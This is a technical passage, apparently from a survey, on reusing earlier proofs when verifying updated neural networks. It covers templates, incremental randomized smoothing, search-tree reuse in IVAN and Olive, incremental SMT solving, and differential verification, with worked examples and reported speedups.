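Das and colleagues attribute much of the variation in ρ to unstable neurons. If a query's ranges fit inside a template's, every neuron that is unstable for the query is also unstable for the template. A template that covers many queries therefore has the unstable neurons of all of them. Suppose ten queries each have ten unstable neurons in a layer of 200. The template could have as few as ten if the queries all share the same ones, but it has at least 100 if they have none in common. Each unstable neuron adds approximation error, so the larger template would probably be too imprecise to prove anything.

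One way to judge whether templates will help is to measure the share of a layer's neurons that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a chosen proportion of the queries. If this share drops steeply as the proportion rises, different queries make different neurons unstable, and templates are unlikely to help.

The measure was tested on six seven-layer networks for each of two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with each of the six trained by a different method. More queries fit inside a template in later layers, and more fit on networks trained for provable robustness than on ordinary ones. In nearly all cases, layers with more jointly stable neurons also had more queries that fit. The main exceptions were early layers of two CIFAR-10 networks, where most neurons were jointly stable but few queries fit. Having the same stable neurons doesn't guarantee that two queries have similar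 ranges.

### Choosing templates automatically

In earlier methods, people chose the layers for templates by trial and error. Das and colleagues built FastCert, which chooses them by sampling. For each image, it makes one, two or four templates at each candidate layer and tries them on 200 queries. It keeps a layer if enough queries fit its templates to pass the formula's break-even point. If no layer passes, it verifies the remaining queries without templates.

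One test of templates used attacks that can change any three pixels. A 28-by-28-pixel image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check one at a time. Two existing tools, Calzone and CoVerD, reduce this number by proving robustness for larger sets. If the network is robust when ten particular pixels vary freely, it is also robust for all 120 sets of three among them. This still leaves tens or hundreds of thousands of queries per image, which should suit templates well. But the number of pixels allowed to vary can differ greatly between queries, reaching 100 or more in some, so one template can't easily cover them all.

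Das and colleagues ran 750,000 queries for each network, spread over ten images. They tested 48 configurations, combining two query generators, two datasets, six networks per dataset and two kinds of bounds. The baseline was a fixed policy from earlier work that always places one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3.

The fixed policy made verification up to 1.91 times as fast where many queries fit. Where reuse didn't help, it slowed verification by 10.1% on average and by up to 14%. FastCert cut the average slowdown in those cases to 1.6%, and nearly all of the remaining slowdown came from the initial sampling. FastCert was faster than the fixed policy in 46 configurations, equal in one and slightly slower in one. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy.

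The fixed policy often failed because it used the wrong layers. On a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, only 0.5% of Calzone's queries fit inside its templates, and DeepZ ran 9% slower than without them. FastCert chose other layers, where 88.7% of queries fit, and ran 1.17 times as fast as verification without templates. On some ordinary networks, no layer worked, so it was best to use no templates.

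All of these queries ran on the network that produced the templates, so the study measures reuse across queries and has no results for retrained networks. Its formula suggests that after an update, a would fall from several queries' worth of work to one pass through the later layers, because the tool would only have to recheck an existing template. But ρ would also fall if some templates failed the recheck or the new ranges moved outside them. For a developer with thousands of queries per image, making templates is already a small part of the total work, so reducing a would make little difference and the result would depend almost entirely on ρ.

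### Reusing random samples

Researchers can get guarantees for much larger networks if they accept statistical evidence instead of proof. In randomized smoothing, they build a smoothed classifier that adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original classifier f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If f picks one class with high enough probability under the noise, moving the input a small distance can't change the smoothed classifier's answer.

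Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and f picks class c with probability at least p, where p is above ½. The smoothed classifier then answers c for every input within a distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, R is 1.28. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples, with a small chance that the bound is wrong. It can need 100,000 samples for each input, and a compressed network normally needs a new set.

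*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this work by estimating how often the old and new networks disagree. Let ζ be an upper bound on the probability that they give different answers on the same noisy input. The new network answers c whenever the old one does and the two agree, so it answers c with probability at least p − ζ, and its radius is at least σ·Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

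With p = 0.9 and ζ = 0.01, the radius falls only from 1.28 to 1.23. The average measured ζ ranged from 0.006 to 0.010 for networks with 8-bit weights and networks with 10% of their weights pruned.

A tool called IRS needs fewer samples because a probability is easier to estimate when its true value is near 0 or 1. Estimating it to within 0.5 percentage points with 99% confidence takes 216,900 samples if the true value is 0.5, but 41,500 if it is 0.05. A network and its compressed version usually disagree on few inputs, so a small sample is enough to bound how often they disagree. IRS also stores the random seeds and the old network's answers from the first run, so it can recreate the same noisy inputs and run only the new network on them. This takes half as long as running both networks on new noise.

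Reuse adds a second chance of error. If each of the two estimates has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the new guarantee has up to a 0.2% chance of being wrong. Ugare and colleagues allowed the ordinary method the same 0.2% when they compared the two methods.

On a 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 8-bit weights, IRS reached the same average radius in 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, a speedup of 4.1 times. The gain was smaller on a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, where the time fell from 53.9 to 40.6 hours. In a wider set of tests with smaller samples, the average speedup per network ranged from 1.14 to 3.02 times for quantized networks and from 0.87 times (a slowdown) to 2.7 times for pruned ones. The speedups were smallest on ImageNet with 20% of the weights removed, because heavier pruning makes the network disagree with the original more often.

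IRS also loses its advantage when p is very close to 1. With p = 0.999, subtracting 0.01 reduces the radius from 3.09 to 2.29. The tool therefore switches to ordinary sampling when p is above about 0.99.

The method doesn't depend on how the network was changed, so in principle it also applies after fine-tuning. But Ugare and colleagues tested only compression, and fine-tuning may cause more disagreement. At ζ = 0.1, the radius in the first example would fall from 1.28 to 0.84. The transferred radius also can't exceed the old one. If fine-tuning made the network more robust, the developer would need new samples to certify a larger radius.

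### Training networks to stay verifiable after compression

Reuse is possible only if the compressed network still satisfies the property. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) introduces CACTUS, a training method meant to make this more likely. CACTUS builds on certified training, in which the loss includes bounds on the network's outputs over a region around each example. For each batch, it calculates the loss for the full network and for a compressed copy, then updates the weights to reduce the average of the two losses.

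For pruning, the compressed copy is the current network with a randomly chosen share of its weights removed. Quantization is harder to train for because rounding has no useful derivative. Xu and Singh instead let each weight change by at most η, search for the change that raises the loss most, and train the network to do well despite it. If η is at least half the spacing between rounding levels, the worst allowed change is at least as bad as rounding. But the search only approximates the worst case, so this training doesn't guarantee that the rounded network is robust.

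The table compares the certified accuracy of CACTUS on CIFAR-10 with that of SABR, a certified training method that ignores compression, and QA-IBP, which trains for 8-bit weights. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust when each pixel can change by up to 8/255.

| Training method | No compression | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
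|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 35.13% | 12.11% | 1.12% |
| QA-IBP | 22.53% | Not tested | 20.75% |
| CACTUS | 32.65% | 31.89% | 28.81% |

CACTUS loses about 2.5 percentage points before compression and keeps most of the rest afterwards. SABR's collapse is surprising, especially at 16 bits, since the 16-bit format normally changes a weight by at most about 0.05% of its size. In FANC's tests, it changed the layers' values by at most 0.23% on the sampled inputs. The size of the gap may depend partly on how Xu and Singh quantized the networks.

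CACTUS's advantage over SABR on pruned networks depends on the pruning method. When 70% of the weights were removed by deleting whole filters or neurons, CACTUS had a certified accuracy of 30.41% and SABR 22.38%. When individual weights were removed instead, the figures were 32.46% and 31.73%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Training with CACTUS took 41% longer than with SABR for pruning and 23% longer for quantization.

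CACTUS makes a new proof more likely to succeed, but it doesn't transfer any proofs. Xu and Singh ran a verifier from scratch on each compressed network, so the method doesn't reduce the computation needed for a new proof. It could still be useful alongside FANC, whose templates require the compressed network to remain robust.

The protection is also specific to the changes used in training. When weights were quantized to 8 bits, certified accuracy fell from 34.76% to 21.64% for a network that CACTUS had trained for pruning, but only to 28.81% for one trained for quantization. A network trained for both started slightly lower, at 31.87%, and had a certified accuracy of 27.51% with 8-bit weights and 31.20% after 70% pruning.

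## Can the search tree of an old proof speed up the new one?

A branch-and-bound verifier spends about half its effort on cases it can't settle without splitting them. If a proof ends with 100 settled cases, the verifier has bounded 199, because each of the 99 splits followed a bound that was too loose to settle its case. The old specification tree records those splits, so a verifier can go straight to the 100 final cases on an updated network.

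The old tree remains valid after an update because it contains no weights or bounds, though it may become less useful. Ugare and colleagues used this idea to build a tool called IVAN, which works with any branch-and-bound verifier and, unlike FANC, is complete.

### Starting from the old leaves

When the six connection weights of the small network grow by 10%, proving property B (y is at least 0.5) from scratch takes three rounds of bounding. The first round covers the whole input square and fails, so the verifier splits on h2 and bounds each of the two cases. With the old tree, the verifier starts from that split and bounds only the two cases.

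A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so a search from scratch that builds this tree takes 2L − 1 rounds. Starting from the leaves takes only L rounds if they all pass. In Ugare and colleagues' example with four ReLUs, this reduces nine rounds to five. The speedup is less than twofold, assuming every round takes the same time and the new network would have needed the same tree.

To save more time, IVAN has to make the tree smaller. The original verifier chose each neuron to split using a heuristic that quickly estimated which split would help most. Some of those choices were probably poor, and the finished tree shows which ones.

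### Scoring the old splits

For each node n of the old tree, let LB(n) be the verifier's lower bound on the output minus the limit in the specification. A value of zero or more means that the verifier has proved the case. If splitting neuron r at node n creates the cases n₁ and n₂, IVAN gives the split a score of

I(n, r) = min(LB(n₁) − LB(n), LB(n₂) − LB(n)).

The score is the smaller of the two improvements because the verifier has to settle both cases. In the original small network, the linear lower bound on y is 0.5 for the whole square and 1 in each case after a split on h2, so that split scores 0.5. A split on h1 would score 0 because the input to h1 is never negative, so one case would be empty and the other would be the original problem.

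IVAN then adjusts the heuristic. It averages I(n, r) over every node where the old search split r, which gives the observed score H_obs(r). It combines this with the heuristic's own estimate, H(n, r):

H_new(n, r) = α·H(n, r) + (1 − α)·(H_obs(r) − θ).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the original estimate gets. The threshold θ penalizes neurons whose splits improved the bound by less than θ on average. Ugare and colleagues tried different settings on a digit classifier with 16-bit weights. Reordering the splits, without reusing the tree, worked best with α = 0.25 and θ = 0.01. It gave no speedup with θ = 0, so the speedup depended on this penalty.

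### Removing poor splits

The new heuristic has little effect if the verifier starts from the old leaves, because the old splits are already in place. IVAN therefore prunes the tree first. If a split scored θ or less, IVAN deletes the split and one of its two branches, then moves the other branch up into the split's place. It keeps the branch whose bound changed less, because the undivided case will probably need the same further splits as that branch did.

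The whole method has five steps:

1. Verify the original network, and save the tree and the lower bound at each node.
2. Score every split.
3. Prune the poor splits and adjust the heuristic.
4. Bound every leaf of the pruned tree using the new network's weights.
5. Split any undecided leaf with the adjusted heuristic, and continue until the verifier has proved every case or found a counterexample.

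In the four-ReLU example, the first split, at the root, helped little. IVAN removes it and keeps a branch with two splits and three leaves. All three leaves pass on the updated network:

| Method | Nodes in starting tree | Nodes in final tree | New splits | Rounds of bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Old tree, starting from its leaves | 9 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Adjusted heuristic, no tree | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
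| Pruned tree and adjusted heuristic | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. If the starting tree has S nodes and the final tree has F, the verifier bounds the (S + 1)/2 starting leaves and the F − S nodes it adds, for a total of F + (1 − S)/2 rounds. A larger starting tree lets the verifier skip more rounds, but the final tree can't be smaller than the starting one. An old tree with many useless splits can therefore take more rounds than starting from scratch.

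### Why the result is sound for any new weights

The leaves of a specification tree cover every input in the region, whatever the network's weights are. Each split divides a case by whether one neuron's input is negative, so every input falls into one of the two new cases. Ugare and colleagues extend this to the whole tree by induction. The undivided problem covers the region, and each split replaces one leaf with two that together cover the same inputs. Pruning also preserves coverage, because once IVAN removes a split, the remaining cases no longer include a condition on that neuron and so also cover the inputs from the deleted branch.

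The weights determine which inputs belong to which leaf. In the original small network, the split on h2 divides the square along the line x1 = x2. The earlier fine-tuning on a single example changed h2 to ReLU(1.06·x1 − 0.97·x2 + 0.06). This moves the dividing line to 1.06·x1 + 0.06 = 0.97·x2, but the two cases still cover the whole square.

The verifier then bounds each leaf with the new weights. Where the input to h2 is zero or positive, the fine-tuned network computes y = 2.81 − 2.25·x1 − 0.12·x2, which falls to 0.44 at x1 = x2 = 1. This input is a counterexample to property B, so the verifier reports that the property is false, even though the tree IVAN reused came from a successful proof.

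The method also stays complete. No path through the tree splits the same neuron twice, so the search must end. If every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and the bound is exact.

A verifier stops splitting a case as soon as its bound reaches the limit, so a typical tree has leaves that passed only narrowly, even if the property holds by a comfortable margin. A small change in the weights can push the bounds of these leaves back below the limit, so they are more likely than others to need further splitting.

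### How large a last-layer update can be

Ugare and colleagues also calculate how far the last layer's weights can change before the old tree stops being enough. They write the specification as a requirement that a weighted sum of the outputs is at least zero, with the coefficients in a vector C. The old tree still proves the specification if the size of the update, δ, satisfies

δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖·η).

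Here δ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, and LB is the lowest bound among the old tree's leaves. ‖C‖ is the length of the vector C, and η is the greatest possible length of the vector of values entering the last layer, according to the ranges the verifier computed.

The proof compares the two networks at the same input. The earlier layers haven't changed, so the last layer receives the same vector z in both. If its weights change by a matrix E, the outputs change by Ez and the weighted sum changes by at most ‖C‖·δ·η. If this bound is at most LB, the sum can't fall below zero.

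For property B, the old tree proves that y is at least 1, which is 0.5 above the required minimum. The only output has a coefficient of 1, so ‖C‖ = 1. The vector (h1, h2) is longest at x1 = x2 = 1, where it is (2, 0), so η = 2. The theorem therefore allows an update of size up to 0.5/(1 × 2) = 0.25, assuming the bias stays the same. This bound is exact here. If the weight on h1 goes from −1 to −1.25, the output at x1 = x2 = 1 falls to 3 − 1.25·2 = 0.5, and lowering the weight any further would make the property false.

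Any update within the limit keeps the property true, so a developer who had stored LB and η would only need to measure the weight change, without bounding any leaf again. But the limit can be very small for a realistic classifier. Suppose 256 neurons feed the last layer and each can reach 1, so η is as high as 16. If LB is 0.1 and the specification compares two class scores, which makes ‖C‖ equal to √2, the limit is 0.0044. An update of that size, spread evenly over the 2,560 weights of a ten-class output layer, changes each weight by less than 0.0001. Larger updates may still be safe, but the developer would have to bound the leaves again to find out.

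Ugare and colleagues changed weights throughout the network in their experiments, but their theorem covers only the last layer. They left limits for changes in other layers, and for the full method with pruning and reordering, to future work.

### Speedups on quantized networks

"Incremental Verification of Neural Networks" tests IVAN on five image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons and on the ACAS Xu networks. Each update rounded the network's weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as running the same branch-and-bound method from scratch on the image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu (geometric means).

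The next table instead compares total times over all the problems that the baseline solved. A value below 1 means the method was slower than starting from scratch.

| Classifier | Weights | Old tree only | Adjusted heuristic only | Full IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 16-bit | 2.51× | 2.71× | 4.43× |
| | 8-bit | 1.07× | 1.64× | 2.02× |
| Digits, convolutional | 16-bit | 1.62× | 2.15× | 3.09× |
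| | 8-bit | 1.27× | 1.34× | 1.71× |
| CIFAR-10, basic | 16-bit | 1.02× | 1.57× | 2.52× |
| | 8-bit | 1.08× | 1.53× | 1.78× |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 16-bit | 1.43× | 1.51× | 1.87× |
| | 8-bit | 0.75× | 1.62× | 1.53× |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 16-bit | 1.64× | 2.29× | 3.21× |
| | 8-bit | 1.15× | 1.13× | 1.25× |

Every classifier gained less from IVAN with 8-bit weights, which have larger rounding errors. The adjusted heuristic, which uses the old proof to help choose neurons to split, usually contributed more than the old tree's order of splits. On the wide classifier with 8-bit weights, using the unpruned tree was slower than starting from scratch, and the full method was slightly slower than the adjusted heuristic alone.

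IVAN solved every problem that the baseline solved, plus 13 on which the baseline ran out of time. The speedups don't include those 13.

Nearly all the savings came from a few hard problems. On the fully connected digit classifier with 16-bit weights, 12 of the 98 solved problems took 89% of the baseline's time. The time for one of them fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speedup, because pruning reduced its tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the verifier had to bound only 14 of those. Without that problem, the overall speedup on this classifier would have been about 2.7 times instead of 4.4. On problems whose old tree had five nodes or fewer, IVAN took about as long as the baseline.

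For ACAS Xu, the baseline splits the input ranges instead of the ReLUs, so the tree records which range the verifier halved at each step. Reusing the tree reduced the total time by a factor of 9.5 with 16-bit weights and 3.1 with 8-bit weights. These problems suit tree reuse because they need many splits. The average tree in the 16-bit tests had 285 nodes. Wei and Liu's online verifier also reuses branches that split input ranges.

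The image-classifier baseline bounded each case with a linear-programming solver on a CPU. Tools that run on GPUs can process many cases at once, so skipping half the cases might save them a smaller share of their time. Ugare and colleagues also tried a simpler form of reuse, giving a commercial optimisation solver the old solution as its starting point, but this made little difference to the running time.

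### When the old tree slows verification down

In a separate test, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to 2%, 5% or 10%, and ran 100 problems for each classifier:

| Classifier | 2% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65× | 1.57× | 0.87× |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97× | 0.57× | 0.57× |
| CIFAR-10, basic | 1.29× | 1.09× | 0.69× |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.42× | 1.08× | 0.96× |
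| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.32× | 1.06× | 1.05× |

At 2%, IVAN was faster than the baseline on all five classifiers. At 10%, it was slower on four of them, and on the convolutional digit classifier it took almost twice as long as the baseline at 5% and above.

The slowdown happens because the verifier can't undo the splits it inherits. If the old tree has 100 leaves but the new network needs only ten, starting from the old leaves takes 100 rounds, while starting from scratch takes 19. Pruning helps only if the old scores identify splits the new network doesn't need.

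Retraining from scratch can cause the same problem by changing which neuron computes what. If the small network has grown by 10% and its hidden neurons have also swapped places, the old split is useless. The verifier bounds both old leaves and then still has to make the useful split, which takes four rounds, one more than without the tree.

A developer can limit the time lost to an unhelpful old search tree by running two searches at once, one that reuses the tree and one that starts from scratch, and stopping when either finishes. This uses twice the processing power, but the result never arrives much later than it would if the developer had only started from scratch.

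### Checking likely counterexamples first

IVAN reduces the number of cases to check but doesn't try to check them in the best order. The order makes no difference if the property still holds, because the verifier has to prove every leaf. But if the update has made the property false, the verifier can stop at the first counterexample. Zhang and colleagues designed a tool called Olive for this situation.

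Olive uses two pieces of information from the old tree to guess where a counterexample is most likely:

- **Depth.** A case deep in the tree has more neurons fixed, so its bounds involve less approximation. If the analysis finds a candidate counterexample there, it is more likely to be genuine.
- **Lower bound.** A case with a low bound came closer to breaking the specification on the old network, so a smaller change could push it over the limit.

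The greedy version of Olive checks the deepest leaf first and breaks ties by choosing the one with the lowest bound. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a four-ReLU network whose old tree has four leaves at the same depth, with lower bounds of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The updated network breaks the specification, and Olive finds a counterexample in one round by starting with the leaf at 0.5. IVAN takes three rounds, and a search from scratch takes six.

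The old bounds can also misdirect the search. After a different update to the same network, the leaf whose old bound was 0.5 yields only a spurious counterexample. The greedy version keeps dividing that leaf while a genuine counterexample lies elsewhere, and so takes six rounds.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a balanced version, which treats the old leaves like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. It gives each undecided case a reward for looking promising. If k of the network's K neurons are fixed and the lower bound is p, the reward is

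σ·k/K + (1 − σ)·p/p_min,

where p_min is the lowest bound in the old tree and σ sets the balance between depth and bound. Both p and p_min are negative, so a lower bound gives a higher reward. A leaf takes the highest reward found among the cases below it. Olive then chooses the leaf with the largest value of

reward + c·√(2·ln T / t),

where t is the number of cases that it has examined under that leaf and T is the total for all the leaves it has tried. The second term is larger for leaves that it has examined less, so Olive regularly returns to neglected ones. A higher c makes it explore more. In the example where the greedy version takes six rounds, the balanced version takes four.

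Both versions are sound and complete, because they still prove every leaf before they report that the specification holds.

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 robustness problems, using five original networks and 15 modified ones. Olive clearly outperformed IVAN on problems with counterexamples and performed about as well on the others. The researchers adjusted the size of each input region until the old proof needed a sizeable tree, usually of 100 to 500 nodes. The results therefore cover problems with a substantial search to reuse and leave out the easy ones that make up much of an ordinary workload.

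A tool like Olive should be most useful after updates that break many properties. However, an ordinary attack, which searches for an unsafe input without trying to prove anything, can often find counterexamples before branch and bound begins. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* also orders cases in a similar way when searching from scratch, so part of Olive's benefit may be available without an old proof.

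### Reusing the reason that settled each case

IVAN and Olive bound each leaf from scratch, without reusing the calculation that first settled it. Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023) try to reuse that calculation too in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. Their tool, DeepInc, is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The constraints describe the input region, the network and an unsafe output. If they have no solution, the specification holds.

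DeepInc builds on Reluplex, a 2017 verifier that also splits on ReLUs. Within each case, Reluplex keeps a list of linear equations and repeatedly rearranges them to search for values that satisfy every constraint. It closes the case if it finds an equation that no values within the variables' ranges can satisfy.

For property B, in the case where the input to h2 is zero or positive, the solver looks for an unsafe output, meaning y below 0.5. One arrangement of the equations gives y = 3 − 2·x1. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at least 1, so the solver closes the case because it contains no unsafe output.

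For each closed case, DeepInc stores the splits that led to it, the arrangement of the equations and the equation that produced the contradiction. After an update, it arranges the new network's equations the same way and checks whether the corresponding equation still produces a contradiction. If the small network's weights have grown by 10%, the equation becomes y = 3 − 2.42·x1. The right-hand side is at least 0.58, so the contradiction remains and DeepInc closes the case without a search. If the weights have grown by 20%, the equation becomes y = 3 − 2.88·x1. The right-hand side can now be as low as 0.12, so the equation no longer produces a contradiction.

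On larger networks, the check depends on tight ranges for the variables in that equation, so DeepInc first narrows them with linear programming. If the old network had a counterexample, DeepInc looks for a new one in the same case and in nearby cases.

Yang and colleagues found that DeepInc was faster than solving from scratch in most cases, by up to several orders of magnitude when the property held both before and after the update. Whenever DeepInc was slower, they found evidence that the update, though small, had substantially changed the network's behaviour and made the problem harder. They measured the speedups against Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, so the figures aren't comparable with IVAN's.

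### Why learned conflicts don't survive a weight change

An activation pattern records which neurons in a network have positive inputs and which have negative ones. Each case in a ReLU-splitting search fixes part of the pattern. A learned conflict is a partial pattern that no network input in the region can produce while also producing an unsafe output.

Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to Marabou in March 2026. Their tool passes the stored conflicts to a SAT solver, which works only with true-or-false statements, so running it is much faster than analysing the network. The solver can also deduce new facts. For example, if a conflict rules out the combination "neuron 1 positive, neuron 2 negative" and the current case has neuron 1 positive, then neuron 2 must be positive.

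The proof that reusing conflicts is sound covers queries on the same network. Suppose the second query's input region lies inside the first's, and the second query has no additional unsafe outputs. If an input in the second query matched a conflict from the first and gave an unsafe output, that input would also be in the first query's region. Because the network is the same, it would produce the same activation pattern and the same unsafe output there. The conflict rules out any such input in the first query, so the second can't contain one either.

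A weight change breaks this argument because the same input can now produce a different pattern and a different output. In the original small network, no input that makes h2's input zero or positive gives an output below 0.5, so a verifier could store "h2's input is zero or positive" as a conflict for property B. If the weights grow by 20%, the input x1 = x2 = 1 matches that pattern and gives y = 0.12. A verifier that reused the conflict would skip the case containing this counterexample. If it also reused the matching conflict for negative inputs to h2, it would skip the whole search and report a false property as proved.

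Every leaf of a successful proof tree is also a conflict, since it describes a combination of neuron states under which the verifier found no unsafe output. IVAN can use these combinations on a new network because it treats them as cases to prove again. A tool could recheck other stored conflicts the same way, but each recheck would take a round of bounding, and conflicts are useful mainly because they avoid this work.

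Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion before designing DeepInc, judging that reusing learned clauses wasn't suitable for fine-tuned networks. Incremental SAT solvers work well when only a few constraints change, because clauses learned from the unchanged ones remain valid. But fine-tuning can change every constraint that describes the network, even if it changes each only slightly.

Elsaleh and colleagues mention one method, residual reasoning, that does carry information between networks. It applies when a verifier has analysed a simplified network and needs to analyse a more detailed one. The simplified network is built to cover the behaviour of the detailed one, so some of what the verifier has ruled out for the first is also impossible for the second. A network updated by training has no such relationship to the old one.

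Reusing conflicts helped moderately on a single network. Elsaleh and colleagues looked for the largest robust region around each of 1,000 digit images. Reuse reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185.

### Tests on fine-tuned networks

Ugare and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both give fine-tuning as a reason to reuse search trees, but neither group tested fine-tuned networks. Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks changed by quantization or random noise, and Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on networks changed by quantization or by pruning 0.1% to 12% of the weights. Zhang and colleagues didn't quantize their larger networks because doing so could change the networks' behaviour too much, which suggests that Olive also depends on the two networks being very similar.

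Yang and colleagues came closer to the retraining case by using DeepInc for repair. Their procedure extends ART, which trains a network until it satisfies a property it had violated, and uses DeepInc to check whether the repair has worked. They limit how much the weights can change so that most other properties are likely to still hold. These updates come from training, but they target a specification and stay close to the original weights, which ordinary fine-tuning on new data does not do by default.

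Elsaleh and colleagues took the queries for one of their experiments from a real retraining loop. The loop trains a small network to certify that a spacecraft's docking controller is safe, verifies the network, adds any counterexamples to the training data and trains the network again. It produced 680 queries, of which 491 were hard enough to need their input regions divided. Reusing conflicts made solving these 491 queries 1.92 times as fast on average. But the tool shared conflicts only between a query and its subdivisions, and carried nothing over from one round of training to the next.

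The noise test is therefore the main guide to how trees would perform after full fine-tuning. Ugare and colleagues argue that even 2% noise on every weight changes a network more than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning does in practice, which would put typical fine-tuning in the range where IVAN saves time. But they didn't measure this for fine-tuning, and the size of the weight change may be the wrong comparison. Training may alter a network's behaviour more than noise of the same size, because it moves the weights together in a direction that changes the output, while random changes partly cancel out when a neuron adds up its inputs.

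Reusing the search tree should work best when only the last layer is fine-tuned. The hidden neurons stay the same, so every old ReLU split divides the input region along the same boundary, and only the final bound in each leaf can change.

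## Can the difference between the old and new networks be bounded directly?

A verifier can compare the old and new networks directly and prove that their outputs stay close on every input in a region, instead of using stored bounds, templates or search trees to analyse the new network. This is called differential verification, and it is the closest counterpart to regression verification, which proves that two versions of a program behave the same. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) note in *ReluDiff* that the term comes from program verification, where the new version is checked against the earlier one.

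Almost any change to a network's weights shifts its outputs a little, so the old and new networks will rarely be exactly equivalent. Differential verification therefore looks for a number d such that, for every input in the region, the new output is within d of the old one.

### Using the old margin

A bound on the difference can carry an old property over to the new network. Suppose the old proof shows that the output f(x) is at least L + m throughout the region, where L is the limit in the specification and m is the margin. If the new output f′(x) is never more than d below the old one, then

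f′(x) ≥ f(x) − d ≥ L + m − d.

When d is no larger than m, the right-hand side is at least L, so the new network satisfies the specification too. This holds regardless of how the verifier proved the old property. The same value of d also works for every specification on the same region and output whose margin is at least d.

However, the old proof must leave a margin, and verifiers often stop as soon as they have proved the property. In the small network, linear bounds prove property B (y is at least 0.5) with no margin, so almost any update would make that proof unusable. Splitting on h2 gives the full margin of 0.5. A developer who expects updates may therefore want the verifier to keep tightening the bound after it has proved the property.

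If the six connection weights grow by 10%, the new output is 3 − 1.21·(h1 + h2), where h1 and h2 are the old hidden values. The output changes by −0.21·(h1 + h2). Since h1 + h2 is at most 2, the output falls by at most 0.42, and property B still holds. If the weights grow by 20%, the output can fall by 0.88, so the argument fails for property B, which is now false. Property A still holds because its margin is 1.5.

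The argument can also fail when the property is true, because the output may drop most where the old output was high enough to absorb the drop. If an update lowered y by 0.6 only near x1 = x2 = 0, where y was 3, property B would still hold even though d exceeds m.

The direction of the change also matters. If a developer prunes h2 from the original small network, the output becomes 3 − h1, which is up to 1 higher than before and never lower. This increase can exceed the margin of 0.5, but property B still holds because only a decrease in the output could violate it.

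A classifier chooses the correct class c when c scores higher than every rival class. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call c's lead over a rival the pairwise classification margin. The new network still chooses c throughout the region if each margin shrinks by less than the lower bound that the old proof established for it.

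Bounding the change in one score's lead over another is better than bounding the change in each score separately. If all we know is that each score changes by at most e, the lead could shrink by 2e. With a lead of 0.8 and e = 0.5, that bound is too loose to show that the lead stays positive, even if the update raised every score by 0.5 and so left every lead unchanged. A tool can bound the change in the lead by adding a final layer to both networks that subtracts one score from the other.

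Li and colleagues run verification on Ising solvers, hardware that searches for the best setting of many two-valued variables called spins. Spins are scarce, and one of their main test networks, a digit classifier, has only 96 hidden neurons. One of their ways to save spins is a theorem on transferring robustness certificates for pruned networks. In principle, the margin argument works in both directions, so a developer could verify a smaller pruned network and carry the result back to the original, but the margin must then come from the pruned network. In the example above, the result for property B carries over from the original to the pruned network. It doesn't carry back, because the pruned network's margin is 0.5 and the original's output can be lower by 1.

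### Tracking the difference neuron by neuron

Computing each network's output range and subtracting can greatly overestimate d, because it compares the old output at one input with the new output at another. With 10% growth, the small network's old outputs lie in [1, 3] and its new ones in [0.58, 3]. Subtracting gives a possible fall of 3 − 0.58 = 2.42, nearly six times the true figure, even though both ranges are exact.

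In a simple test, Paulsen and colleagues joined a network to a copy of itself so that the combined network computed f(x) − f(x), which is always zero. The verifier ReluVal ran for several hours without proving that the result stays near zero. DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds, can't prove it however long it runs. ReluDiff, the tool Paulsen and colleagues built, proved it in less than a second.

ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart and computes a range for the difference between them, layer by layer. Let hᵢ be the old value of neuron i, and let δᵢ be its new value minus its old one. Let wᵢ and w′ᵢ be the old and new weights from neuron i to some neuron in the next layer. If the bias stays the same, that neuron's input changes by

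Σ (w′ᵢ·δᵢ + (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)·hᵢ).

Like the earlier bound on weight changes, the sum separates inherited differences from new ones. If the two networks are identical, every term is zero, which is why the test was easy for ReluDiff.

The difference then passes through the ReLU. Each neuron in a pair can be always positive, always zero or unstable, so there are nine combinations. If both neurons are always positive, the difference is unchanged. If both are unstable, the ReLU can shrink the difference but can't enlarge it or reverse its sign. So if the inputs to a pair of neurons differ by at most 0.1, their outputs also differ by at most 0.1, even if each neuron's values range over hundreds.

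In the small network with 10% growth, the difference in h1 lies in [0, 0.2] and the difference in h2 in [−0.1, 0.1]. The output therefore falls by at most 1.1·(0.2 + 0.1) + 0.1·(2 + 1) = 0.63. This bound is far below 2.42 but still above the margin of 0.5.

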